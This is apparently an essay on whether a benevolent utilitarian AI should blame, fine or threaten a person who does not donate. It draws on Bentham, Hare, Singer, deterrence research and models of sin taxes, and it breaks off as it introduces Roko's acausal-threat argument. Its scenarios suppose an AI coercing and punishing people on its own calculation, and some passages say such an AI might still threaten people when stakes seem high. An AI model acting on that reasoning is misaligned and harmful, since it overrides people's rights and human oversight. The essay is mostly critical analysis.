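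Bentham classes punishment as inefficacious when the penalty is announced only after the act, when the person has never heard of the penalty, or when she does not know that the act tends to cause harm. The first case is one difficulty with punishing people for what they did before an AI existed. The list also covers Maria if she has never heard of the programme. A penalty cannot make her fund a programme she does not know about, although a general threat against non-helpers might make her look for something to support.

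Bentham also exempted small children, because distant penalties do not yet influence what they do. He thought the usual explanation, that a child has no "vicious will", was relevant only as a way of saying that the threat would not work. By this reasoning, a strong enough present bias would exempt Maria too. Hers is probably much too weak for that, since a person with a β of 0.89 still gives most of the usual weight to what happens next week. If she disagrees, a threat can work as long as she fears the penalty more than she minds taking the money from her family.

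To judge whether punishment is profitable, Bentham counted four harms. People who obey lose what they wanted to do, people who disobey are afraid and then suffer the penalty, and those who care about them suffer in sympathy. Suppose that a payment does an amount of good b, that paying under threat costs the payer c, and that each person who holds out brings about harm h through fear, punishment and sympathy. If a share p of non-helpers give in, the threat does more good than harm only when

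p(b − c) > (1 − p)h.

If helping does 100 units of good (b) and places a burden of 10 on the helper (c), and punishment does 30 units of harm (h), at least a quarter of non-helpers must give in for the threat to break even. The burden is small for the Maria who delays, since she wanted to pay anyway. It is larger for the Maria who disagrees, and if it rises to 40, a third must give in. The Maria who does not know will not give in, and her punishment will surprise her.

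Bentham added circumstances that can make an otherwise profitable punishment unprofitable, several of which apply here. One is a "multitude of delinquents". Most people do less than a utilitarian would ask of them, so if a threat persuades only a few to change, the AI still has a great many people to punish. Another is the value of the offender's services, which the AI loses if Maria becomes frightened or resentful and refuses to help with anything else. A third is public displeasure. Most people regard giving as optional, so they would probably object to a penalty for not giving.

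Punishment is needless when instruction would work as well as fear. Bentham made this point about people who spread harmful doctrines about duty, writing that "the pen is the proper weapon to combat error with, not the sword". If Maria does not help because she does not know, informing her is plainly enough. If she delays, a payment form that the AI has filled in for her is probably enough. If she disagrees, information will help only if her preference rests on a factual mistake, and the donors studied by Caviola and colleagues often kept their preference for a local charity after reading the explanation. Even then, offering her a reward or finding another donor might do less harm than threatening her.

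On Bentham's principles, the AI has little reason to punish Maria if she delays or does not know about the programme. The case for punishing her is strongest if she has thought about the programme and does not want to pay for it, but in that case she also has the best reason to deny that the AI has any right to punish her.

### Blame as a tool

Utilitarians can judge blame by its results, because blaming someone is itself an act. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian deciding which qualities to praise should consider how useful the praise will be, not how useful the quality is. J. J. C. Smart later gave the example of a man who pulls a stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and finds that he has saved Hitler. The rescue had terrible results, but it would be foolish to discourage people from rescuing each other.

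Maria's failure to pay can therefore be wrong and still not worth blaming. If a reproach would put her off charity altogether, the AI should not reproach her. It might do more good by thanking her for the £5 she dropped in a collecting tin, even if she ought to have given £50. Blame does less harm than a fine, so it will pass Bentham's tests more often. But unlike a fine, blame bothers people because they take it as a sincere judgment about them. If Maria learned that the AI blames people only when doing so has good effects, she might stop caring what it thought of her.

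Some utilitarians doubt that there is a definite point at which Maria begins to do wrong. Alastair Norcross argues that actions are only better or worse than one another, because it would be arbitrary to call the second-best action wrong when it is only slightly worse than the best. On this view, giving £50 is better than giving £40, which is better than giving nothing, but Maria is not required to give any particular sum. In *Degrees and Demands*, Mason accepts that moral reasons come in degrees but argues that morality still makes demands, and that these sometimes come in degrees too. If Norcross is right, morality does not set a threshold for blame or penalties, so an AI that wants one has to choose it for its effects.

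### What a perfect reasoner would ask of limited ones

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians should not expect people to calculate the effects of everything they do. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person considers all the details of a situation and everyone it affects, and reaches the judgment a utilitarian would make. At the intuitive level, she follows fairly simple principles she has learned, such as keeping promises and not lying.

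Hare argued that people need simple principles partly because they cannot learn very complex ones. No two situations are exactly alike, so a useful principle must also be general enough to carry over from one to the next. Someone who worked everything out afresh would be like a driver who had to decide at every moment how to use the wheel and the brake. People are also tempted to "cook" their reasoning in their own favor. For example, a person in trouble easily persuades herself that a lie will do her a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone. Hare therefore wanted the principles to be part of a person's character, so that she feels bad about breaking one even when she is right to break it. He refused to call them rules of thumb, because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt.

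In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare illustrated the two levels of moral thinking with two imaginary characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the web reference *Philosophers*). It can see all the consequences of an action at once and judges every case on its merits. The prole has human weaknesses to an extreme degree, cannot think critically at all, and has to rely on principles learned from others. Real people are somewhere in between.

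An archangel who wanted Maria to do as much good as possible would give her a principle such as "give £50 on payday" rather than tell her to maximise total welfare. The principle is easy to remember and hard for her to argue her way out of. To maximise welfare, she would have to compare a hundred charities, and every month she could find an excuse for keeping the money. If she has accepted the principle, some guilt when she breaks it is useful. But the archangel would not blame her for failing to work out that £63 would have been better, since nobody asked her to.

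No real AI has the archangel's knowledge of every consequence, and one that badly wanted Maria's money could rationalize punishing her, as people do. Even a powerful AI should therefore not be free to judge case by case whether to punish her. Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI should have a precautionary rule against attacking humans, which would hold even when an attack looked like a good idea. Hare's reasons for giving people such rules also apply to an AI that can make mistakes.

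Hare also thought that everyday principles should not ask for more than people will accept. Thomas Nagel objected in his review of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books. Hare had written that he might have much stricter principles if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. Nagel replied that Hare was letting his natural partiality override the demands of impartiality. If stricter principles would do more good once people accepted them, then by utilitarian standards it is wrong to reject them merely because they are hard.

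Peter Singer dealt with the same problem by separating what people ought to do from what it is useful to demand of them. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the 1972 essay that includes the drowning child, he argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. For Maria, this could mean giving until another pound would hurt her as much as it helped someone else. Singer considered an objection from Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson that people may lose respect for a moral code that requires them both to refrain from murder and to give away everything they do not need, and so do neither. He replied that which line between duty and generosity gets the best results is a question of fact. He also thought the objection took too little account of how much people's giving depends on what those around them expect. In *The Life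 You Can Save* (2009), he proposed a public standard of about 5% of income for most comfortable people and more for the rich, although he still believed they ought strictly to give more.

The public standard that raises the most money can be lower than what people ought to give. Suppose that one person in a hundred would meet a standard of 50% of income and the rest would give nothing. The average gift would be 0.5% of income. If a fifth of people would meet a standard of 10%, the average would be 2%, and if half would meet a standard of 5%, it would be 2.5%. An AI that wanted to raise the most money would ask for 5%, even if it believed that everyone ought to give half. It would also have reason to blame only people who gave less than 5%, because blaming those who met the standard would weaken it. Whether the AI should hide its true opinion is a separate question about secret moral rules.

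### Difficulty and ignorance

Outside utilitarianism, people usually think that blame depends on what someone could have done, how hard it was and what she knew. The most basic excuse is being unable to help, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If Maria has no £50 to spare, she does nothing wrong by not giving it. Her tendency to put things off is a weaker excuse. A person with modest present bias finds the form harder to complete than it looks, but she is able to do it, since she would complete it if she had a firm deadline.

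Nelkin (2016) argues in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* that how much blame a person deserves can depend partly on how difficult the right action is and how great a sacrifice it requires. Hartford (2022) argues in *Difficulty & quality of will* that difficulty matters when it makes us less sure that the person cared too little. If someone misses a friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm, she may still care about her friend. But if she stays home on a mild evening because she finds it such an effort to support her friends, the difficulty doesn't excuse her, because it comes from not caring enough.

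The Maria who delays may care about the programme but keep putting off the form because it is a small nuisance, or she may find it a nuisance because she does not care much. The AI could find out by filling in the form for her and asking whether she wants to send it. If she accepts, she probably cared all along, and the AI gets its £50 a month without blaming anyone. If she makes another excuse, the form was probably not what was stopping her.

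How much concern people expect also depends on who is in need. Hartford describes a film in which a father runs from an avalanche and leaves his wife and children behind. His wife has reason to resent him, but not to resent the waiter for running too. By this standard, Maria owes far more to her own children than to strangers abroad, and most people would not blame her if she spent the £50 on them. Hartford also draws on Gideon Rosen's distinction between basic decency and full moral decency, which means always doing what one knows to be right, whatever the personal sacrifice. A utilitarian AI may want full decency from everyone, but it would have to explain why basic decency is not enough to protect a person from punishment.

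Ignorance of fact is usually a good excuse. *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (Harman 2019) describes Anne, who gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to believe is a cure. She is blameless if she has been responsible about what she believes. Carla spoons something into a man's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or poison, and she is to blame because she knew the risk. If Maria has never heard of the programme, she is like Anne. If she suspects that her money could save lives and avoids finding out because she would rather not know, she is closer to Carla.

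Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of right and wrong excuses people from blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists whether blame requires awareness of wrongdoing as one of the two main debates in its field. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that moral ignorance can excuse, while Harman thinks that it does not. She describes a Mafia member who kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money and sincerely believes he is doing right. He knows that he is killing an innocent person for money, and that does not trouble him enough. For Harman, people are blameworthy when they act from too little concern for what matters morally, whatever they believe about morality. Writing about criminal law in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) takes ignorance of wrongdoing to bear on culpability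 and criticises a theory by David Brink for failing to account for it.

Whether the Maria who disagrees is blameworthy depends on how this dispute is resolved, supposing the AI is right about what she ought to do. She knows what £50 would achieve and believes that she may spend it on her family. On Rosen's view, she is blameless if she has thought about the question responsibly, while on Harman's, she is blameworthy if her choice comes from caring too little about strangers. But we can be much less certain that Maria is wrong than that the Mafia member is. Harman's clearest examples are killings that almost everyone condemns, while thoughtful people disagree about how much they owe to strangers. To blame Maria on Harman's principle, an AI would need to be confident that it, and not Maria, is right about what she owes them.

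### Whether scope insensitivity is an excuse

Almost everyone responds weakly to large numbers, but a common failing can still be blameworthy. Harman's examples include ancient slaveholders who never considered that slavery might be wrong, a failing many of their contemporaries shared. But because weak responses to large numbers are so widespread, they probably reveal little about any one person. If generous and selfish people alike would pay almost the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, the AI cannot infer that Maria is selfish from her doing the same.

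According to Hartford, a difficulty can lessen blame when it produces a bad attitude, but not when it results from one. Scope insensitivity could in principle result from a bad attitude, since someone who does not care about strangers will not bother to count them. But people also neglect how long their own pain lasted, and nobody would say this is because they do not care about themselves. So scope insensitivity seems to be mostly a limit on how people think and feel, which makes it a fairly good excuse.

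Scope insensitivity excuses only some failures to help. It may explain why Maria offers £50 whether a programme would save ten people or ten thousand, but not why she would offer nothing. Saving one life would be reason enough to send the £50, and she agrees that the programme saves lives. If she gives nothing, the AI has to consider present bias, a different preference or ignorance instead.

Scope insensitivity is a weaker excuse once someone has seen the figures side by side. If Maria sees that one programme would save ten lives and another a thousand for the same £50, and still chooses the smaller one, she can no longer say that the number meant nothing to her. The AI can easily show her that comparison, so it has little reason to blame her before it has tried.

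### Using people, and what they owe

Many people who accept that punishment should do some good would still object to an AI that punished Maria because the expected benefits outweighed the harms. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. If the AI fines Maria to frighten her neighbours into paying, it makes her suffer for a purpose she may not share, and her own conduct only gives it an occasion to do so. The objection is stronger if the AI picks a few non-helpers out of millions to punish as examples. Bentham might well have favored this by his own arithmetic, because the rest would be spared.

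A utilitarian can reply that the AI has already counted Maria's suffering, and that if three people die because it refuses to threaten her, they have a complaint too. The utilitarian can add, as Hare would, that an AI should follow a firm rule against making examples of people, because everyone would live in fear of an AI without such a rule. Nagel largely accepted this kind of defence. He thought Hare's utilitarianism was unlikely to justify obvious atrocities in practice, and agreed that a general revulsion against torture is better than a readiness to consider it case by case. But he doubted that usefulness explains why it is wrong to betray someone who trusts us. Likewise, if it is wrong to make an example of Maria, it seems wrong because of what it does to her, not because the policy would alarm other people.

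The Maria who disagrees may also object that she owes the AI nothing, because she never adopted its goal or promised to help with it. Hare thought that people could settle such disagreements by imagining themselves in the position of everyone affected. Nagel answered with the example of a libertarian who opposes being taxed to support poor single mothers and their children. The libertarian can say, without any mistake of logic or fact, that taxing others for his sake would be wrong even if he were one of the children. He and a utilitarian disagree about what people owe one another, and Maria and the AI may disagree in the same way.

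A utilitarian can accept that Maria owes the AI nothing, but argue that she owes the £50 to the people it would save. A child drowning in a pond has a claim on a passer-by who never agreed to rescue children, and the AI is only asking on behalf of people who are too far away to ask Maria themselves. States already make people pay for programmes they dislike, and fine them if they refuse.

This reply shows that Maria may have a duty she never accepted, but it does not show that the AI may enforce it. People often have duties that no bystander may punish them for neglecting, such as the duty to visit a lonely parent. A state usually announces taxes in advance, lets people challenge them in court and lets people vote for someone who will change them. An AI that fined Maria based on its own calculation would give her none of these protections. A utilitarian can count the resulting resentment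 and insecurity as further harms, which may be large enough to rule out punishment in almost every realistic case. But Maria's objection is that the AI has no right to fine her, even if the benefits outweigh the harms.

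## What biased minds do to threats and rewards

A threat does good only if it changes what people do, so Bentham's test of whether punishment is profitable depends on the share of people who give in. That share depends on how people weigh an uncertain, delayed penalty, and some of the biases that keep Maria from paying also affect how she weighs it.

### How large a penalty has to be

The standard economic model of deterrence, which means changing what people do by the prospect of a penalty, comes from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people break the law for the same reason they do most other things, because they expect to be better off. Suppose that an offence brings someone an income Y, in money or satisfaction, and that with probability p the courts convict her and impose a penalty equivalent to losing f. Her expected utility is

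p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where U(x) is how much she values an income of x. She commits the offence if this exceeds what she could get by using her time and money in other ways. For Maria, the "offence" is keeping the £50, and an AI could make it less attractive by raising either p or f.

Becker did not recommend deterring every offence, because deterrence has costs of its own. He wrote the total loss to society as

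L = D + C + b·p·f·O,

where D is the damage that offences do, C is the cost of catching and convicting people, and O is the number of offences. The factor b converts the offender's loss into a loss to society as a whole. It is about zero for a fine, since somebody else receives the money, and above 1 for most other punishments, such as prison, because they also cost or hurt other people. A benevolent AI would have to count the same three losses.

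If people respond only to the average penalty, which is the chance of conviction p times the penalty f, then halving p and doubling f saves money on police and courts without changing people's behavior. Becker pointed out that the cheapest policy would then be to catch very few people and punish them very severely. An AI that believed this might threaten people with a tiny chance of something terrible.

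Bentham gave legislators a similar rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He argued that a penalty too small to outweigh the profit of an offence is "cruelty even to the offender himself", who suffers without making anyone safer. The profit usually comes at once and for certain, while the penalty comes later, if at all. Bentham therefore wanted the penalty to increase in proportion as it becomes less certain and more delayed, though never beyond what its purpose requires. If the AI would punish Maria only one time in ten, it should threaten ten times the penalty that would be enough if punishment were certain. But this works only if Maria minds the larger penalty ten times as much.

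### How scope insensitivity widens the gap

Suppose that Maria could help 1,000 people instead of 10 with the same sacrifice. Her help would then be worth 100 times as much to the AI. If her own motive grows with the number of people raised to the power of 0.2, which is near the top of the range in the surveys of public goods, it becomes only 2.5 times as strong. Say that the sacrifice counts as 10 units to her and her wish to help ten people counts as 2. Her wish to help 1,000 people then counts as only 5, so she will not help in either case. If her concern grew in proportion to the number of people, it would count as 200 for 1,000 people, and nobody would need to threaten her.

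Scope insensitivity therefore gives the AI more reason to want to pressure her. A modest incentive would close the remaining gap of 5 units if she felt the incentive at full strength.

People may also show diminishing sensitivity to severity, so that each added unit of a penalty deters less than the one before. This differs from scope insensitivity, since someone who ignores the difference between ten strangers and a thousand could still see clearly that ten years in prison is much worse than one.

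### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the biases combine, and are not data. Imagine a large group of people who have no motive of their own to help. Helping costs each of them an amount c, and these costs range evenly from 0 to 10. Each person who helps does 20 units of good for others. The AI threatens a penalty s for not helping, which would come after T years with probability p. A person helps if

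p · β · δᵀ · sᵅ ≥ c.

As before, δ is ordinary yearly discounting and β is present bias. The exponent α sets how quickly the felt severity of a penalty grows with its actual size. If α is 1, doubling the penalty doubles the motive to avoid it. If α is 0.5, the AI has to quadruple the penalty to double the motive.

Let p be 0.5, T be 10 years and δ be 0.97. An unbiased person has β = 1 and α = 1, so each unit of penalty gives her 0.5 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.37, units of motive. To move even those who need 10 units of motive to act, the AI must threaten a penalty of 10/0.37, or about 27. If people instead have β = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the penalty s must satisfy 0.26 × √s ≥ 10, so √s must be at least about 38.7 and s about 1,500.

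If the threat moved everyone, the AI would never have to carry it out, and its size might not matter much. But some people will never hear of the threat, will not believe it or are unable to help. Call their share u. Everyone else now helps, doing 20 units of good at an average cost of 5, which is a net gain of 15. Each unreachable person has an even chance of suffering the penalty. As in Bentham's test, the full threat is better than no threat only if

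15(1 − u) > 0.5 · s · u.

Without bias, the threat does net harm once unreachable people exceed about 53% of the group. With both biases, that threshold falls to about 2%. The biases therefore raise the penalty the AI needs and weaken the case for making the threat.

| Case | Penalty that moves everyone who can be moved | Share of unreachable people above which it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 27 | 53% |
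| Present bias only (β = 0.7) | 39 | 44% |
| Diminishing sensitivity only (α = 0.5) | 736 | 4% |
| Both | 1,500 | 2% |
| Both, but the penalty is certain and immediate | 100 | 13% |

Diminishing sensitivity accounts for most of the effect. Present bias adds substantially to it, but alone makes only a moderate difference. A β of 0.7 also implies stronger present bias than most estimates do. With a β of 0.89, the estimate for effort in the study of students' computer tasks, the penalty is still about 930 and the limit about 3%.

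The value of α is much more of a guess. If it were 0.8, a penalty of about 97 would be enough and the limit would be 24%. The formula also assumes that people feel a penalty of 1 unit at full strength and underrate anything larger. If they felt penalties of up to 10 units at full strength and underrated only larger ones, the AI would need a penalty of about 150 and the limit would be about 17%. Either change raises the limit well above 2%, but the direction of the result stays the same.

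Another assumption is that suffering grows in proportion to the penalty, while fear of it grows more slowly. But people may respond weakly to very long or heavy penalties because they would get used to them. If a penalty of 1,500 did only about 39 units of harm, people would be judging it correctly, and the threat would do net harm only above 44%.

The result also depends on what is at stake. If each helper did 2,000 units of good instead of 20, threatening biased people would be worthwhile until 73% of them were unreachable. An AI that counts very many beneficiaries could therefore find a threat worthwhile even when most people ignore it. Human biases make threats less worthwhile at any given stakes, but a utilitarian AI that thinks the stakes are high enough will still make them.

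The AI would also have to choose the right size of threat. If it overlooked the biases and threatened 27, it would move only 13% of the biased group. Even if everyone were reachable, it would do more than four times as much harm as good, because it would have to punish everyone who held out. A threat of 375, a quarter of the full one, would move half the group and do more than ten times as much harm as good. Very small penalties are an exception in this model. A threat of 0.25 does a little net good and moves a slightly larger share of biased people than of unbiased ones, though still only about 1%.

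### Charging people who do not notice the charge

Economists who study taxes often conclude that biased people should face larger charges. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, considered someone deciding whether to buy a bag of potato chips at a price P, which will later cost her H in poorer health. She should buy it if her enjoyment exceeds P + H. With present bias, she buys it if her enjoyment exceeds β(P + H), so she buys some bags that she herself would rather have gone without. A tax of

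t = ((1 − β)/β) · (P + H)

corrects her exactly. If the bag costs $1, the harm to health is $2 and β is 0.9, the tax is 33 cents.

People vary, however, and a shop cannot easily charge each customer a different tax. Suppose that a share φ of customers have present bias of strength β and the rest have none, and that how much people enjoy chips varies evenly. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that the best single tax is then

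t* = [φβ(1 − β) / (1 − φ + φβ²)] · (P + H).

If half the customers are biased, the best tax falls from 33 cents to 15. This tax is too small to correct the biased half, and it needlessly deters some of the others. It still does good overall, because a small tax deters self-controlled people only from buying bags that were barely worth the price, while it stops biased people from buying bags they would clearly be better off without. *Optimal sin taxes* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2006) applies the same idea within the usual theory of optimal taxation.

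People may also fail to notice a charge. Farhi and Gabaix, in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, modelled a purchase that does ξ of harm to others and a buyer who perceives only a fraction m of the tax on it. The right tax is then

τ = ξ/m,

so a buyer who notices a quarter of the tax should pay four times the harm. This is Bentham's rule again, with inattention in place of distance. When attention differs from person to person, the best single tax is

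τ* = E[ξm] / E[m²],

where E stands for the average over everyone. If every purchase does the same harm, this equals ξ·E[m] / (E[m]² + var(m)), so greater variation in attention means a lower tax.

Differences in how much people notice a tax can greatly change how large it should be. Farhi and Gabaix cite an online experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones on American sales taxes, which shops add at the till. On average, people acted as if they noticed only 25% of the tax, and the share they noticed had a variance of 0.13. If everyone noticed exactly 25%, the best corrective tax would be four times the harm. With that much variation, the formula gives only 1.3 times the harm.

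Suppose that 19% of people notice the whole tax and the others notice about 8% of it, which gives roughly the same average and variance. If the tax were four times the harm, the attentive people would respond to all of it and give up many purchases that were well worth making. The others would notice an amount equal to less than a third of the harm and barely change what they buy. A lower tax would deter fewer of the attentive people's worthwhile purchases, but it would do almost nothing to correct everyone else's choices.

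Variation among people doesn't always lower the charge. Farhi and Gabaix's formula gives a higher tax if those who do the most harm are also the most attentive. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2007), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, found that under mild conditions the best tax on a harmful good exceeds the average distortion that self-control problems cause. An AI that knew how attentive each person was could avoid the problem by setting a separate charge for each, but two people would then face different penalties for the same conduct.

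These results seem to favor threatening biased people with larger penalties, whereas the worked illustration makes such threats look worse. They differ because someone who ignores a tax still pays it, and the government can return the money to the public, so Becker's b is about zero, whereas nobody else gains when a person ignores a threat of suffering and then suffers. The case for charging inattentive people more therefore applies to fines but not to penalties that only cause suffering.

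If the AI could fine Maria £50 a month and give the money to the health programme, the programme would get its money whether or not the fine deterred her. The fine would effectively be a tax, and Maria could object that the AI has no right to levy one.

A charge can even benefit the person who pays it. Farhi and Gabaix take an example from Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi of someone who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day. Each pack does $35 of harm to her future health, but with a β of 0.7 she ignores 30% of this, or $10.50. If the price rises by $1, she pays about $1 more a day and smokes 0.14 packs less, which spares her 0.14 × $10.50 = $1.47 of harm she had been ignoring. She is about 47 cents a day better off, even before the government returns any of the money.

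The Maria who means to pay and puts it off is in a similar position. In the earlier example of the payment form, waiting a week seemed better to her than completing it today, by 71.2 to 70. A penalty of just over 1.5 units next week for missing this week's deadline would reverse that, since she discounts it to just over 1.2. The penalty is very small compared with the 100 units of satisfaction she keeps postponing. If she agreed to it in advance, it would be closer to help than to punishment. It would not help the Maria who disagrees in this way, because it would not correct any mistake of hers.

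### What happens when penalties change

Most evidence on deterrence concerns crime. It is an imperfect guide to how Maria would respond to a penalty for not giving, because people who commit crimes may be unusually impatient, and most of them know that the law forbids what they do. But it is the best available evidence on how people respond to heavier penalties.

*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009) studies young people in Florida, where courts start to treat people as adults on their 18th birthday and the likely punishment for a felony becomes abruptly harsher. A person changes very little from one week to the next, so if harsher punishment deters, arrests for new felonies should drop suddenly at 18. Lee and McCrary estimated a fall of 2% in the log-odds of offending and could rule out a fall of 11% or more. Using a model of criminal choice based on Becker's, they concluded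 that the elasticity of young people's offending with respect to sentence length is no more negative than −0.13, which means that doubling sentences would reduce offending by at most about 9%.

This weak response has several possible explanations. Lee and McCrary pointed out in an earlier version of the work, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* (2005), that longer sentences deter much more strongly only if people care about the fairly distant future. The extra months come at the end of the sentence, so an impatient person may hardly count them. Diminishing sensitivity would have the same effect. Young people might also not know that the penalties change, although a study by Randi Hjalmarsson suggests that they have some idea. When young American men reached the age of majority, their estimates of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she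 found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

Nagin's *Deterrence*, which updates his influential 2013 review, discusses both studies and three others that he finds convincing. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied a project in Richmond, Virginia, that exposed people with felony records to much longer federal sentences for gun crimes. They compared Richmond with similar cities, and its adults with its juveniles, and found no apparent deterrent effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. They found that arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser. But they concluded that the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit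 of preventing those crimes.

The California result is close to the worked illustration's prediction. A very severe penalty can change behavior, but it is expensive because it must still be imposed on the people it fails to deter. Nagin concludes that lengthening an already long sentence deters very little crime, if any.

The remaining study is the most relevant to Maria, because it concerned getting people to pay money. David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomised trial with people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay, and the researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells". Nagin notes that the penalty had to be unpleasant enough and highly likely, but not severe. Unlike Maria, these people already owed the money under a court order.

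Reviews of the wider literature agree that severe punishment deters crime less than a high chance of being caught. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legitimate work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Nagin argues more narrowly that the certainty of being caught deters crime, and not necessarily the certainty of punishment afterwards.

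Becker noticed that judges considered the certainty of punishment more important than its severity. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least over the range of penalties they face. Diminishing sensitivity offers another explanation. In the worked illustration, doubling the chance of punishment (p) doubles a person's motive to help, whereas doubling its severity (s) raises that motive by only 41% if α is 0.5. Becker's policy of saving money by punishing less often but more severely then fails badly, because each time the AI halved the chance of punishment, it would have to quadruple the penalty to maintain the same motive. This would double the average suffering it imposed on those who held out.

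Still, the importance of certainty does not prove that people are insensitive to severity. Nagin suggests that an arrest brings shame, disapproval from family and friends, and lost standing, regardless of the sentence. If so, catching more people makes both the sentence and these social consequences more likely, while longer sentences increase only the legal punishment. An AI whose demands most people thought unreasonable could not count on Maria's friends to disapprove of her.

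Swift and certain penalties do not always work, either. Hawaii's HOPE programme warned people on probation that any failed drug test or missed appointment would lead almost immediately to a few days in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009 that, in a randomised trial of 493 people, 21% of those in the programme were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% on ordinary probation. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues then tested the approach with about 1,500 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and reported in 2016 that they found no clear overall reduction in arrests. Hawaii's results may have depended on the judge who ran the programme or on how poorly ordinary probation worked there, and the replication gives little reason to expect the same success elsewhere.

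People respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the actual risk, as Tyler (2024) notes in a review. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Steven Durlauf and Nagin that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so a small change in a tiny perceived risk may deter a great deal. This common error might seem to favor rare, severe penalties.

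Suppose, in the worked illustration, that the AI would punish only 1% of those who refuse, but that this error makes people respond as if the chance were 5%. To move the whole biased group, the AI would need a penalty of about 150,000, instead of the 3.75 million it would need if people perceived the chance accurately. Even so, the average harm to each person who holds out would be 1,500, twice the average harm from a penalty of 1,500 with a 50% chance of being imposed.

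The effect of delay is also less certain than the illustration assumes. Nagin points out that wanting to get an unpleasant experience over with is not irrational. If Maria dreaded a penalty for ten years, the delay might make the threat more effective, but the dread would further harm everyone who believed the threat and still refused. Short-run studies could also miss slow changes. *Dynamics of Deterrence* presents evidence that imprisonment policies may deter later generations, which a comparison of arrests just before and after a birthday could not detect.

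Religious belief provides a rough test of how people respond to penalties that are extremely severe, distant and uncertain. Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared 67 countries in 2012 and found that crime was lower where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven. But countries differ in many other ways, and the two beliefs usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) studied individuals in eight communities around the world. Participants divided coins between a distant stranger who shared their religion and either themselves or a neighbour. Those who believed their god punished more and knew more about what people do gave the strangers more. This is also a correlation, and people who already care about distant believers might imagine their god differently.

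If belief in hell does deter people, it does so under favorable conditions that an AI might not have. Believers usually learn about hell as children, from people they trust, and think that God sees everything. The perceived chance of being caught may matter more than the torment. The studies therefore give an AI little reason to think it could get people to help merely by making a distant threat more horrible.

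### Small, immediate rewards

An AI has to carry out a threat only if the threat fails, and then someone suffers. With a reward, the AI gives up something only if the offer works. Threats therefore use few of the AI's resources when people respond strongly to them, but rewards are safer when people may not respond. Biased people respond less to large and distant penalties, which is a reason to offer them rewards instead.

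In the biased group, costs range from 0 to 10 and α is 0.5. If the AI offers these people a certain and immediate reward of 4 units, present bias does not reduce its value, because there is no delay. The reward feels worth 2 units to them, so the 20% whose costs are below 2 help. To persuade the same 20% with a 50% chance of a penalty in ten years, the AI would have to threaten a penalty of 60 units, and the other 80% would suffer an average of 30 units each. For every 100 people, the threat would bring a net gain of 380 units from those who help and do about 2,400 units of harm to those who don't. The reward would bring the same 380 units, and the AI would give out 80 units, which is not entirely a loss if the people who receive them benefit.

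Diminishing sensitivity also limits how well rewards work. To motivate everyone in the group, the AI would have to give each person 100 units for 20 units of good. It would do better to offer small rewards to people who need only a little encouragement and leave the rest alone.

Small rewards can work well when people have no strong objection to what they are putting off. In a trial in Rajasthan, India, that Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues published in 2010, 6% of young children in the comparison villages were fully immunised. The rate was 18% in villages with regular, reliable immunisation camps, and 39% where the camps also gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each visit and a set of metal plates when the child had completed the course. The lentils were worth very little next to protection from measles, but the parents received them that day. These parents were protecting their own children,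 though, and the same reward might do less to make people help strangers.

Similarly, Maria prefers waiting to completing her payment form today by 1.2 units, so a slightly larger reward, available only today, would be enough to get her to complete it. If the AI has misjudged her and she does not care about the programme, she ignores the offer and is no worse off, whereas a penalty would have hurt her even though she was never going to pay.

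Rewards have problems too. The AI may pay people who would have helped anyway, and if it pays only those who have so far refused, it gives others a reason to refuse. The money could also have gone directly to the health programme. Payment may weaken people's existing motives, and so can small penalties. When Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Israel fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and this continued after the fines stopped. Parents apparently began to treat lateness as something they could buy. If Maria came to see giving her £50 as a service the AI paid her for, she might stop giving when the rewards stopped.

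## Roko's argument that a benevolent AI would punish those who did not help

Bentham thought a penalty useless if the person has never heard of it. Roko argued that an AI that does not exist yet, and so cannot announce a penalty, could still deter people living now, because some of them would work out for themselves what it was going to do. His argument relies on an acausal threat, meaning a threat that nobody communicates and that works only if its target predicts what the threatener would do.

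### What Roko wrote

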